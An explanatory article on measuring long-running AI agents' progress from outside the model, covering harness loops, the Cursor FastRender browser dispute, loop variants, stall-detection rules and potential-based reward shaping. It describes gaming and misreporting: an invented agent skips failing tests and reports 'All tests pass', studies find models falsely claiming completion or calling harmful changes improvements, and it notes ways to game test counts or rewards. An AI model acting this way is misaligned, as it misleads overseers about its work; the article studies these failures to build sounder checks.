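# Measuring an AI agent's progress from outside the model

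## What counts as progress, and who measures it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task in repeated steps, using tools. Besides taking in and producing text, as any language model does, it can open files, run programs or send messages, and it receives the result of each action before taking the next. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that starts its sessions, runs its tools and controls whether it continues. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this as Agent = Loop(LLM + Harness), where LLM stands for large language model.

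### How a harness keeps an agent going

Most long-running agents involve two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, the model calls tools, reads the results, edits files, runs tests, and eventually writes an answer and stops. The harness runs the outer loop. The programmer Armin Ronacher writes in *The Coming Loop* (2026) that the harness checks after each attempt whether the work is actually finished. If it isn't, the harness can keep the task going after the model has declared it done, by continuing the same session, adding a message, opening a new session or passing the task to another machine.

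Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has such an outer loop as a built-in command. The user types a condition, for example that all tests in a certain folder pass (Anthropic, *Keep Claude working toward a goal*). After every turn, a second, smaller model reads the condition and the conversation so far and classifies the condition as not yet met, met, or impossible. If the verdict is "not yet met", Claude Code starts another turn with the smaller model's reason as guidance. Other loops run on a timer or wait for an event. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) sorts loops partly by what ends them, and the routines at the end of its list run until somebody turns them off.

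"Long-running" can mean hours of nearly unbroken work, or a task that stays open for weeks while the agent mostly waits. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Kiran Prakash, 2026) gives the example of an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for the goods. Even the "always-on" agents in Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) are inactive most of the time. An event starts the agent, which works for a while, saves notes for next time and stops until the next event.

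People now delegate large pieces of work to AI agents. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that, in a sample of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 25.6 percent had delegated at least one task that a model estimated would take a person more than eight hours.

People don't usually read every step of such a run. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found some form of human involvement in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones, partly, it suggests, because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Users of Claude Code approved 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a test for the same article, 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among routine ones. They blocked about 17 percent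 of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts. Those prompts concern safety, and a person can approve a file edit without checking it closely and still follow the work. But someone who misses a destructive command after fifty prompts probably isn't keeping careful track of whether each edit helped.

The user comes back in the morning to a long transcript (the record of what the agent wrote, did and saw) and a cheerful summary, and wants to know whether the agent is making progress.

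### Activity, claimed progress and progress

Activity, claimed progress, and actual progress are easy to confuse. Activity is what the agent has done or used, such as steps, tokens (the small chunks of text that models process and providers bill for), lines of code, and commits (saved sets of changes). Claimed progress is what the agent reports. Actual progress means the agent has moved closer to the goal.

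In an invented example, an agent works for six sessions to repair a program that fails twelve of the tests that come with it. Each test runs some part of the program and checks the answer.

| Session | What the agent does | Lines changed | What it reports | Failing tests, current suite | Failing tests, original suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | Repairs the date parser | 40 | "Fixed four tests" | 8 | 8 |
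| 2 | Rewrites the error handling | 900 | "Much more robust, nearly done" | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | Changes a shared rounding routine, which repairs three tests and breaks five | 310 | "Fixed three more tests" | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | Traces seven of the ten failures to that routine | 0 | "Still investigating" | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | Corrects the routine | 6 | "Minor cleanup" | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | Marks the last three tests to be skipped | 3 | "All tests pass" | 0 | 3 |

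Sessions 2 and 3 account for 1,210 of the 1,259 changed lines, but they made the program worse. The report after session 3 is accurate but omits that five tests that used to pass now fail. Session 5 improved the program most, with only six changed lines, and its report understates the improvement. By the end, the agent claims complete success, although three faults remain.

In session 4, the agent changed nothing and the number of failing tests stayed the same, yet anyone watching would say it had got closer to the goal because it had located the fault. Observers want to measure the distance to the goal, but they usually can't do so directly, so they use the number of failing tests as a stand-in.

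Real agents' reports go wrong in both directions too. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had models handle simulated customer-service cases and end each message to the customer with a tag for the stage of the task: still gathering information, ready to act, something changed but not finished, or complete. They determined the correct tag by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and checking its state. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the correct tag at least 87 percent of the time before acting and after completion, but only 6 to 12 percent of the time in the middle of the task.

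Most of the mid-task errors understated progress. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82 to 90 percent of the wrong tags named a stage the task had already left. The newer GPT-6 Astra got every mid-task tag right, once the researchers ignored a formatting wrapper, but named the correct stage in only 48 percent of cases after the work was complete. "Progress" here means only the stage of the task, which is a coarser measure than distance to a goal. The errors are more striking because the models had only four tags to choose from.

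Reports of progress can also change when the progress itself does not. In a separate set of scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues removed a tool that the model needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False claims of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 percent, even though the state of the task was unchanged.

Models' estimates of their percentage progress are also unreliable. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that, without special training, models' step-by-step estimates differed by less than two percentage points between runs that eventually succeeded and runs that failed. Training widened the gap to between 6 and 32 points, so the estimates can improve, though these were small models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In an experiment in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and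 Choi, 2026), an agent called all 54 of its changes improvements, although 56 percent of them had brought no measurable gain or had done harm.

### Four questions to ask of any measure

The alternative is an external progress measure, a quantity computed from the state of the work or the world without relying on the agent's account of it. It often comes from a validator, a program such as a compiler or test suite that checks the work and reports the result. The quality of these measures varies a lot, and asking four questions is a fairly good way to judge it.

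One test of a progress measure is whether it can be read without relying on the agent's word. Whether a count of failing tests qualifies depends on who runs the tests. The smaller model behind Claude Code's goal command is a transcript judge, meaning that it judges from the conversation alone, without running commands or opening files. Anthropic therefore advises users to choose conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate. Raw test output in a transcript is much better evidence than a summary, but the agent still chose which tests to run and when. Park and Choi point out that if the agent merely writes that the numbers went up, a transcript judge has only that sentence to assess. The Claude Code documentation also describes a stricter arrangement, in which the harness runs the user's own script after every turn and the script determines whether the condition is met.

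*Can the agent change the measure?* In session 6 the agent could edit the tests, and it brought the count to zero by changing three lines. Anthropic suggests adding constraints to the goal, such as that no other test file changes, but a transcript judge would still have to enforce them from the conversation alone. It is safer for the harness to run a copy of the original suite, kept where the agent can't reach it. The 3 in the table's last column comes from running such a copy.

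A measure of progress should change when the task advances, and only then. In session 4, the count of failing tests stayed the same although the agent had found the fault. The count can also fall without progress, even when the agent can't change the tests. If the agent writes code that recognizes the exact inputs of three tests and returns the expected answers, the count falls by three, but the program is as broken as before. This is called gaming a measure, which means improving the measured value without improving what it stands for, whether or not the agent intends to.

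Counts of activity fail both demands. Claude Code halts a goal when the agent makes no progress, which its documentation defines as several turns in a row without using a tool. The rule is sensible for an agent that is only chatting with its judge. But it would not catch the 900-line rewrite in session 2, and a count of activity would show no progress for Prakash's ordering agent, which is right to stay silent for three weeks while the goods are on their way.

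A measure can reach its final value before the task is done. When no tests fail, whether the program works still depends on how much of it the tests cover, which the agent can't control if the suite covered little to begin with. An empty queue of bug reports doesn't prove that the bugs are fixed, since closing a report is easier than fixing a bug. Some measures have no final value. Sign-ups on a web page can always go higher, so the number may show improvement for months without showing that the work is complete.

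Few measures pass all four questions, but one that fails some of them can still be useful if the person relying on it knows which. The number of failing tests, when the harness gets it by running the original suite, does well on the first two questions and only moderately on the others. The agent's own report fails the first two outright.

### Measuring during a run and grading at the end

Most evaluation of agents happens after the work is over, when a benchmark checks the final state. For the invented run, that check would find three failures, down from twelve, which looks respectable. But the result would come too late for anyone to undo session 3, and it wouldn't show that the largest piece of work in the run achieved nothing.

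Measuring progress during a run helps with decisions that can't wait for the end: whether to continue, go back to an earlier version, stop paying or call a person. The harness has to decide whether to continue after every turn, even when it has no good evidence. With a usable number, it can apply a simple rule, such as stopping after a long stretch without a new best value. Measuring during the run matters even more for an always-on agent, because it has no finished result to grade.

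A final grade can take a lot of time and resources to produce, and the agent never needs to see it. A measure used during the run has to take few enough resources to repeat, and its results must be comparable from one step to the next. Such a measure may not exist. Ma and colleagues note that tasks graded only by their outcome offer no objective truth about progress along the way, so they had to compare successful runs with failed ones instead.

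There's a reasonable case that outside evaluation is often unnecessary. An engineer at Anthropic, describing a harness that builds whole applications, began with a separate evaluating agent that tested the application after every stage of the build. When a stronger model arrived, he cut this to a single check at the end. He concluded that the evaluator is worth using only on tasks beyond what the current model does reliably alone. That seems right for builds lasting a few hours, where a bad result wastes an afternoon. It's less reassuring for runs of several weeks, which people tend to use for tasks at the edge of what the model can do.

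Ronacher raises a different objection, that a harness needs only a signal useful enough to drive another iteration, not an objective one. He has seen this work for porting code, performance experiments and security scanning. But with code that has to last, he has found that each pass adds another small local defense, and the program looks sturdier while becoming harder to understand. A signal can therefore be good enough to keep a loop running without showing whether the loop is making progress.

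Using a measure to steer the run also changes how far people can trust the measure. Goodhart's law, which began as economist Charles Goodhart's observation about monetary policy in the 1970s, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target. Park and Choi apply the law to agents that judge their own work, where the verdict "done" is itself a target and an agent can get better at earning it without improving the real outcome. This pressure is small when the agent never sees its grade, but continual when a number is used after every turn to decide whether the agent may stop.

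## Lines and commits in Cursor's browser experiment

On January 14, 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, described the results of letting agents work on large programs for days or weeks. The most ambitious program was a web browser called FastRender. Wilson Lin wrote in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents had worked on it for close to a week and produced over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, posted on X that the browser "kind of works". His post drew more than six million views (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build*).

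Two days after the announcement, a programmer tried to compile the browser, which means translating its source code into a program that can run. The attempt failed with 34 errors.

### Planners, workers and a judge

Cursor first set up all the agents as equals. Each one read a shared file, claimed a task and locked the file while updating it. Agents held the locks too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three. Dropping the locks helped, but with nobody in charge, the agents avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes. Lin writes that the work churned for long periods without progress.

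The team then gave the agents separate roles. Planners read the code and created tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas. Each worker carried out one task and added the result to the shared code. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. The judge was a model too, so its decision was not an external measure.

Cursor later removed the judge to simplify the system. *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin's February follow-up, explains that agents were reasonably good at following instructions to completion. In the next version, the lead agent had to plan, supervise, edit and decide whether the work was finished, and it sometimes declared completion too early. The final design split planning from coding again. It isn't clear whether the week-long browser run still used a judge, because the January post describes one,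 but the follow-up gives that run's commit rate when describing the final design.

### The dispute over whether it worked

In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, the pseudonymous critic embedding-shapes (2026) also checked the last hundred commits and found none that compiled cleanly. The project's continuous integration (CI), a service that automatically builds and tests each change, was failing too, but changes had gone into the shared code anyway. Some of the CI failures came from errors in the service's own configuration, so the compiler errors are stronger evidence of problems in the browser itself. Cursor had also published no build instructions and had not identified any version that worked.

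Lin, posting on Hacker News as wilsonzlin, replied that there had been some build errors, which were now fixed, and that the failing CI test was not a standard check. Another user asked whether an agent or a person had made the fixes. Others found signs of Cursor's agent in one of the commits and several user names in the rest, which doesn't establish who made the fixes.

By January 19, an outsider could build and run the browser. Simon Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a blog entry named after Cursor's post, used the new instructions to build it on a Mac. It displayed Google's home page and his own blog legibly, but with a garbled tab name and a huge plus sign near the search button. The instructions for *FastRender* still included a warning that the code might be unstable. On January 22, Lin showed Willison the browser loading GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN (Willison,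 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). The pages were usable but slow to appear, and JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, was switched off. Jonas Nelle, a Cursor engineer, told Goldman that he wouldn't replace Chrome with it.

The critic was right that the code Cursor had published didn't build, but went too far in suggesting that it never had. A hundred commits is about six minutes of work at the run's peak rate of about 1,000 commits an hour. The suggestion that the agents never ran the compiler also looks wrong, since Lin described compiler feedback as part of the method and the harness he showed Willison was running compile checks. However, the working version appeared only after the complaints, and nobody has established that the agents would have produced it on their own.

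### What the counts record

Line and commit counts are external measures because they come from Git, the program that stores the project's history, rather than from the agents' reports. But they do badly on the other three questions. An agent raises them simply by working, they rise even when nothing improves, and they have no known final value because nobody knows how many lines a finished browser needs.

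Suppose one agent writes a 200-line routine and a second agent, unaware of the first, writes another 200-line routine for the same job. A third replaces both with a single 200-line routine, and a fourth undoes the replacement. Without any agent trying to inflate the numbers, the project has gained four commits and 1,600 changed lines, but the browser can do no more than it could after the first commit.

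Counts of FastRender's size vary widely. Lin's post gives over a million lines, Jordan Topoleski of Cursor later told R&D World it was 1.3 million, and other counts run from 1.6 million to over three million. The counts are from different dates, and the repository also held copied code, including a page-layout library called Taffy and a JavaScript parser that Lin had written earlier as a personal project.

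In July, Cursor published output figures alongside an independent test score, a combination the browser experiment had lacked. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin compared the old harness with a redesigned one on rebuilding SQLite, a database program, from its manual alone. The score was the share of queries answered correctly in a test suite the agents never saw.

With the model Grok 4.5, the harness that produced commits faster had the worse run. The old harness made 68,000 commits in its first two hours, about 70 times the pace of the new one. It also produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts, in which two agents' changes to the same file clash, including 7,771 in a single file. The agents had created three separate packages for handling SQL, the database's query language, and the team paused the run because it was getting out of control. The new harness reached 80 percent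 on the tests in four hours.

Line counts were no better than commit counts as a measure of progress. In another configuration, both harnesses eventually passed the whole test suite, the old one with 64,305 lines of code and the new one with 9,908.

After the dispute, embedding-shapes spent three days steering a single agent, which wrote a browser of 20,000 lines. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, judged it a very solid basic renderer and compared it with FastRender, which has roughly 1.6 million lines. The comparison is rough, because a skilled programmer was guiding the agent and FastRender attempted much more. Still, it shows that displaying a page like Willison's blog can take about an eightieth of the code.

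That casts doubt on the estimate in Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) that the code represents roughly 110 person-years of work. The firm converted the number of lines into labor using how fast programmers usually write Rust, the project's language, but the project may not have needed most of that code. The firm's maintainability rating is more useful. It gave the code 1.3 out of 5, among the worst 5 percent of systems it sees, and estimated that changes would take about four times as long as in a well-built program. The firm sells the software behind these ratings, and it didn't test how well the browser displays pages.

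The length of a run, like the amount of code it produces, doesn't show whether the agent completed the task. Bill Chen of OpenAI told Goldman that the length of task an AI can accomplish on its own is a very good indicator of its intelligence. That may be true, but it applies only to tasks the AI accomplishes. Until someone checks the result, a week of uninterrupted work shows only that the harness can keep the agent running.

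### What Cursor could have measured

Cursor's January post gives better evidence for two other projects than for the browser, because it includes a result from outside the agents for each. A rewrite of part of Cursor's own code had passed CI and early checks, though it still needed careful review. A new video renderer ran 25 times faster than before. For the browser, Cursor gave the volume of code and a short video, although several other measures were available.

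| Measure | What Cursor published for the browser | What could improve it without progress |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Over a million | Duplicated or copied code |
| Commits | A peak of about 1,000 an hour | Changes followed by their reversal |
| Whether each commit builds | No figures, only a later description of the error rate | Leaving out the part that fails |
| Match between screenshots and reference images | Images, but no scores | Code that handles only the reference pages |
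| Conformance tests passed | Nothing | Concentrating on areas with many easy tests |

The agents did get feedback from two of these while they worked. Lin told Willison that a lot of verification in Rust comes from compilation alone, and that in the project's earlier stage the agents compared screenshots of their output with a "golden sample", an image of the correct result. They could also consult the official web specifications. The screenshot comparison is the better measure because it concerns what a user would see, while even a program that does nothing can compile.

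A build can also succeed because it covers less. JavaScript was off in the demonstration because an agent had put it behind a feature flag, a switch that disables part of a program, while other work went on. That was probably sensible, but a build that leaves out the JavaScript engine can succeed whether or not the engine works.

Outsiders would have learned the most from conformance tests. Browser makers share a large collection of these, the Web Platform Tests, which check a browser's behavior against the specifications. Servo's *WPT Pass Rates* shows how a browser project can track its score in public. A test counts as one point if it passes fully, or a fraction of a point if only some of its parts pass. Even small AI-built browsers can attempt this. The task list of one built with Claude includes running these tests and recording a first pass rate (*WPT test harness and initial DOM pass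 rate*, pierrelf.com). The project's rules, in *we (web engine)*, also require its own tests to run before each commit.

Neither Cursor's three posts nor Willison's account of the interview gives a conformance pass rate for FastRender. The omission is partly excusable because many of the Web Platform Tests are written in JavaScript, and a browser without it can't run them. But others only compare images, and those would have suited a browser at this stage.

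A pass rate would also have been an incomplete measure, because a design with a fundamental flaw can still pass its early tests. One self-described browser expert, replying to wilsonzlin, agreed that the agents had done more than connect existing libraries, but argued that their rendering loop ignored the web specifications and could never support a real browser engine.

### The case for letting builds break

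Lin doesn't regard the broken commits as a failure of the experiment. His team had tried requiring every commit to be fully correct, but he reports that one small error, such as a typo, could then halt the whole system, as many workers left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. When the team allowed some errors, other agents usually fixed them within a few commits. He describes the resulting error rate as "small and constant". On this view, a strict build rule would have been a good check on each commit, but it would have slowed the project badly.

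Some improvements also require breaking the code for a while. In a later run, the agents split the browser's code into many packages. The code was heavily broken at first, but the agents got it working again within a few days. Cursor's newer harness lets agents break code on purpose. Lin says an agent may change a central piece of code and leave a comment explaining why. Everything that depends on the old version then fails to build, and the compiler errors show which parts still need updating. Each agent that meets one of these errors reads the comment and updates its own part.

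This is a good argument against judging every commit by whether it builds, but it depends on the errors staying few, and Lin published no error counts. The critic found no clean commit among a hundred, which fits both accounts, since Lin himself says the code was perhaps rarely completely clean. The accounts differ on whether the number of errors kept coming back down. A single count of 34 errors can't show whether it did, but compiling a sample of older commits and plotting their error counts would.

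There is also evidence that disorder doesn't always settle. In February, Lin wrote that agents sometimes collided over the same files, but that the system would naturally converge after a short period. In the SQLite run with Grok 4.5, however, the old harness produced merge conflicts at an accelerating rate until the team stopped it. That run used a different model, and merge conflicts aren't compiler errors, but anyone relying on convergence needs to measure whether it is happening.

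While the browser doesn't compile, nobody can take a screenshot of it or run a page through it, so broken code also prevents the better measurements. Commit rates don't show this problem. Separate packages reduce it, because an error in one package blocks only the packages that depend on it.

Lin's remedy is a "green" branch, a second copy of the code that an agent regularly updates from the main one and repairs until it builds. Workers can then keep making changes that break the main copy, while an observer can check how old the latest working version is and what it can do. If the agent had produced even one working version a day, embedding-shapes would have had a browser to run on January 16.

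## Loop variants and rules for detecting a stall

Lin's defense of the broken commits depends on the number of errors coming back down each time. Computer scientists can often prove in advance that an ordinary program loop will end, by finding a quantity that falls with every pass and can't fall forever. They call this quantity a variant, or a ranking function. An agent's harness runs a loop too, but that loop seldom has a variant in this strict sense, so harnesses rely on weaker rules.

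### A quantity that runs out

Alan Turing presented the idea in *Checking a large routine* (1949), at a computing conference in Cambridge. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) reproduces his example, which calculates a factorial (1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to n) using only addition. Someone checking the routine has to verify that it gives the result the programmer claims and, separately, that it stops. To help the checker verify that it stops, Turing wanted the programmer to supply a quantity that keeps decreasing and reaches zero when the machine stops.

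The general form comes from Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*. It gives each state of the program a value V from a well-ordered set, meaning a set in which every nonempty subset has a least member. The whole numbers from zero upward are one example. If every pass lowers V, the loop must end, and the proof takes a few lines:

- Suppose the loop never ended. Its states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on would give V(s₀) > V(s₁) > V(s₂) > … without end.
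- These values form a nonempty set, so one of them is the least.
- But the next value in the sequence is lower still, which is a contradiction.

If V takes only whole-number values and starts at n, the loop can make at most n passes. Positive fractions don't work, because V could keep decreasing forever, from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4 and so on.

The method is attractive because it turns a claim about the whole run into a check on single steps. Anyone who had a variant for an agent's task could tell from one session whether that session had brought the task closer to its end.

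In *Yet another note about termination*, Edsger Dijkstra answered an editor who had doubted his statement that every proof of termination needs a decreasing quantity. He replied that if a loop is certain to end, the largest number of passes that could remain is such a quantity, because each pass lowers it by at least one. So such a loop always has a variant, but this one is little help in practice, since someone who already knew how many passes were left wouldn't need a proof.

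No algorithm can find a variant for every loop that has one and also report when a loop has none. Leike (2013) derives this from the halting problem in *Ranking Function Synthesis for Linear Lasso Programs*. Such an algorithm would determine for every program whether it ends, which no algorithm can do.

The search for a variant often succeeds for particular programs. In *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose variants for 358 C programs that terminate, and a conventional verifier confirmed one for 333 of them. Before checking the proof, their system checked that the model had not changed the original program, because the model could have altered the loop to fit its proof, as the agent in the invented run altered the tests.

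A variant proves only that the loop ends. A loop that counts down from 12 to 0 and then prints "all tests pass" has a valid variant, even though it repairs nothing. Floyd treated correctness as a separate proof that if the program stops, its answer is right.

### Combining several counts

A count of the remaining work can rise while the work is going well. Dijkstra, in *A small note on the additive composition of variant functions*, imagines a rail yard where each move either removes a train that is down to a single car or splits a longer train in two. Twice the number of cars minus the number of trains is a variant because every move lowers it by one. A split adds one train, and a removal takes away one car and one train. The number of trains alone is not a variant, since a split increases it. With a single train of five cars, the variant starts at 9, and the yard is empty after nine moves.

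An agent that translates a program from one language to another has a similar problem. A newly translated file often brings compiler errors with it, so the error count rises when the agent does what it should. One solution is to record three numbers (files not yet translated, compiler errors, failing tests) and compare them in that order, the way a dictionary orders words. If the number of untranslated files has fallen, the triple has fallen, whatever happened to the other two numbers. If it is the same, the compiler errors decide, and if those are the same too, the failing tests decide. This is called lexicographic order. In an invented port, it works like this:

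| Pass | What the agent does | Files not yet translated | Compiler errors | Failing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | Translates the parser | 1 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | Corrects a shared type definition | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | Translates the last file | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| 4 | Repairs the remaining errors | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 5 | Corrects the date format | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | Corrects the sorting order | 0 | 0 | 0 |

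The error count rises twice, and the number of failing tests jumps to 7 in pass 4 because no test could run before the program compiled. The triple still falls on every pass. It can't fall forever, because the file count can fall only finitely many times. Once the file count has stopped falling, the error count can only fall or stay the same, and once the error count has also stopped falling, the same is true of the number of failing tests.

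Turing's factorial routine has a triple of this kind: the distance left in the outer loop, the distance left in the inner loop and the position within the current pass. Turing also offered a single number as an alternative, 2⁸⁰ times the first distance plus 2⁴⁰ times the second plus the position. The weights are so large that a fall in one term outweighs any rise in the terms after it. For the port, 1,000,000 × files + 1,000 × errors + failing tests would work, provided the errors and the failing tests both stay below 1,000.

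Without such a limit, the loop still ends, but nobody can predict how long it will take. Filliâtre's *An example from EWD 673* gives a small program of Dijkstra's in which y can jump to any whole number each time x falls by one. The pair (x, y) falls on every pass, but the number of remaining passes has no upper bound. A port in which one file could produce any number of errors would be just as unpredictable.

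The order of the three numbers also affects how an agent could game them. Because one fewer untranslated file outweighs any number of errors, replacing each file with an empty one lowers the triple as fast as translating it properly. An honest agent that finds a bad translation and starts the file again raises the triple.

### Stopping after a stretch without a new best

Real agents seldom produce such a tidy table. An agent may spend a session reading code, or fix one error and expose ten others. Floyd's method requires a proof that each step lowers the count, and nobody can prove this for a language model's edits.

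A harness could force the number of failing tests down by discarding every change that doesn't lower it. Starting from 12 failing tests, it would accept at most 12 changes. But it might reject changes forever, and it would also reject any change that temporarily raises the number on the way to lowering it.

A weaker rule prevents endless runs but lets the count stall or rise for a while. The harness records the lowest count so far and stops the run after k passes in a row without a new low, where k is called the patience.

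This rule limits the length of a run if the measure is a whole number that starts at n and the run also stops when the measure reaches 0. Each new best is at least 1 lower than the one before, so there can be at most n of them. Each must also arrive within k passes of the previous one, or the run would already have stopped. A run that reaches 0 therefore takes at most n × k passes. A run that stalls has the same limit, because it has at most n − 1 new bests, followed by k passes without one. With 12 failing tests and a patience of 5, the limit is 60 passes.

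In effect, the rule gives the loop a variant equal to k times the best value, minus the number of passes since that best. In the example it starts at 5 × 12 = 60. A pass without a new best lowers it by 1. A new best lowers the first term by at least 5 and resets the count of passes, which adds back at most 4, so the total still falls by at least 1.

But this variant describes the harness's own records, and it decreases whether or not the program improves. The loop could stop after 60 passes with one test still failing, or after 5 passes with all 12 failing. The harness should therefore report why the loop stopped.

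The limit also depends on the measure being a whole number. A program's running time could improve forever by smaller and smaller amounts, so a harness that measures it should count only improvements above some fixed size. If tests occasionally pass by luck, one lucky result can set a best score that the agent won't match for a while, and the harness may then stop a run that is still improving.

Choosing k is harder than calculating the limit. The invented run with 12 failing tests shows what a small k can do:

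| Session | Failing tests, original suite | Best so far | Sessions since the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

With a patience of 3, the harness stops after session 4, when the agent has located the fault but hasn't corrected it. With a patience of 5, it lets the agent continue to session 5, where changing six lines lowers the count by seven.

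Even a loop that is certain to end can look stalled. In an example from Li and colleagues, each pass subtracts y from x and then adds 1 to y, and the loop ends when x is no longer positive. If x starts at 5 and y at −3, the values of x after each pass are 8, 10, 11, 11, 10, 8, 5, 1 and −4. A harness that tracked x with a patience of 5 (five passes without a new low) would stop the loop after the fifth pass, four passes before it would have ended.

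Tracking y as well would have shown it rising steadily toward the point where x had to start falling. Leike's thesis introduced variants for such cases, which follow one quantity until it runs out and then switch to another. For an agent, the counterpart of y may be how much it has learned about a fault, which is rarely available as a number.

A large k wastes passes when the agent is stuck. At k = 50, an agent that makes no progress from the start still uses 50 passes, and the limit for 12 failing tests rises to 600. A single value may not suit the whole run, because agents probably fix the easy failures first, so new bests come further apart toward the end. A reasonable starting value for k is one longer than nearly all the gaps between new bests in earlier successful runs. After stopping, the harness can restore the best version and try a fresh session, or ask a person.

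### Rewarding each decrease

The rule has to compare each count of failing tests with the lowest so far, rather than with the previous count. If any fall reset the stall counter, an agent could keep the run going forever by repeatedly breaking and repairing one test, so that the count alternated between 8 and 9.

The same flaw appears if the agent earns something for every fall in the count, such as a reward in training or extra budget during a run. In the invented run, the count fell by 4 in session 1 and by 7 in session 5, a total of 11. But it fell by only 9 overall, from 12 to 3. The agent would have earned the other 2 by undoing damage from session 3.

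Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem when they trained an agent to balance a bicycle and drive it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998). They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. At first, they rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but didn't punish it for driving away (Klassen, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, 2016). It learned to drive in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters.

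Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this. Their method gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount, a factor that makes later rewards count for less. Without discounting, γ is 1, and the extra rewards over a run of T steps add up to

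(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)) = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes, leaving only the first and last. A run that returns to its starting state therefore earns nothing extra. If the potential is minus the number of failing tests, breaking a test loses exactly what repairing it earns, and the invented run earns 9.

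Klassen gives a small version of the bicycle task, in which each ordinary step has a reward of -1 and the final step to the goal has a reward of 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each step forward raises that step's reward to 2, while a step back still gives -1. Going forward and back therefore gives a total of 1, so the bicycle can collect more reward by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward, a step back loses that 3, and the round trip totals -2, as it did without the bonus.

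Ng and colleagues proved that extra rewards of this form never change which policy is best (a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state). These rewards shift the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount, the potential of that state, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. Any other extra reward, except one that only rescales the original reward, could make a worse policy come out best, and the designer would need to know more about the task to rule this out.

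An ideal potential is the value of the best possible continuation from each state. If each step has a reward of -1 and there are no other rewards, this value is minus the expected number of steps left under the best policy, and that number is close to Dijkstra's count of remaining passes. Designers usually have to estimate it. On a grid where moves succeeded 80 percent of the time, Ng and colleagues estimated the number of steps left as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In a version where the agent had to collect flags in order, their estimate depended on how many flags it already had, much like counting the tests that pass.

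Potential-based rewards close only one loophole. If the agent deletes a failing test, the count of failing tests falls and stays down, so the deletion earns as much as a repair. The proof also compares policies by the original reward, so it offers no protection if that reward was wrong.

### What harnesses use in practice

The simplest rule is a cap on the number of steps. Shrivastava (2026) writes in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* that loops in which several models work together almost always end this way. The number of steps left falls by one each time whatever the agent does, which makes it a strict variant but also means it contains no information about the work. An easy task therefore keeps running after the answer is good enough, and the cap may stop a hard one just before the agent solves it.

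Any cap will stop some runs that would have succeeded. Floyd gave a program that searches for proofs as an example of one that can't be guaranteed to end. For some statements it would search forever, and a version that always stopped would miss some statements the original could prove. An agent looking for a fault is in much the same position, which is a reason to set the cap high and use other rules to catch stalls earlier.

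#### Repeated actions

Some harnesses detect when an agent keeps doing the same thing. OpenRouter, a service that gives programs access to many companies' models, includes a detector for this in its agent toolkit, but it is off by default. It counts a repeat when the model makes the same tool call again after receiving the result. Five identical calls sent at once count as one. Using other tools in between doesn't reset the count, but changing the inputs does.

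When the count reaches a threshold, the harness can block the call, hand one turn to a stronger model or stop the run. Blocking alone doesn't end the loop, because a model can keep requesting the blocked call until some other limit stops it.

DeepEval's *Agent Loop Detection*, part of a toolkit for testing AI applications, scores an agent's record from 0 (stuck) to 1 (clean). It looks for at least three identical tool calls, for consecutive outputs that are at least 85 percent similar, and for functions that end up calling themselves. The score is a weighted average of the three checks, and this can hide a severe problem. By the published formula, an agent that makes the same call 600 times but does nothing else wrong scores 0.60, which is above the default passing mark of 0.5. (The documentation shows 0.4 for a similar case, but its own arithmetic beside that figure comes to 0.60.)

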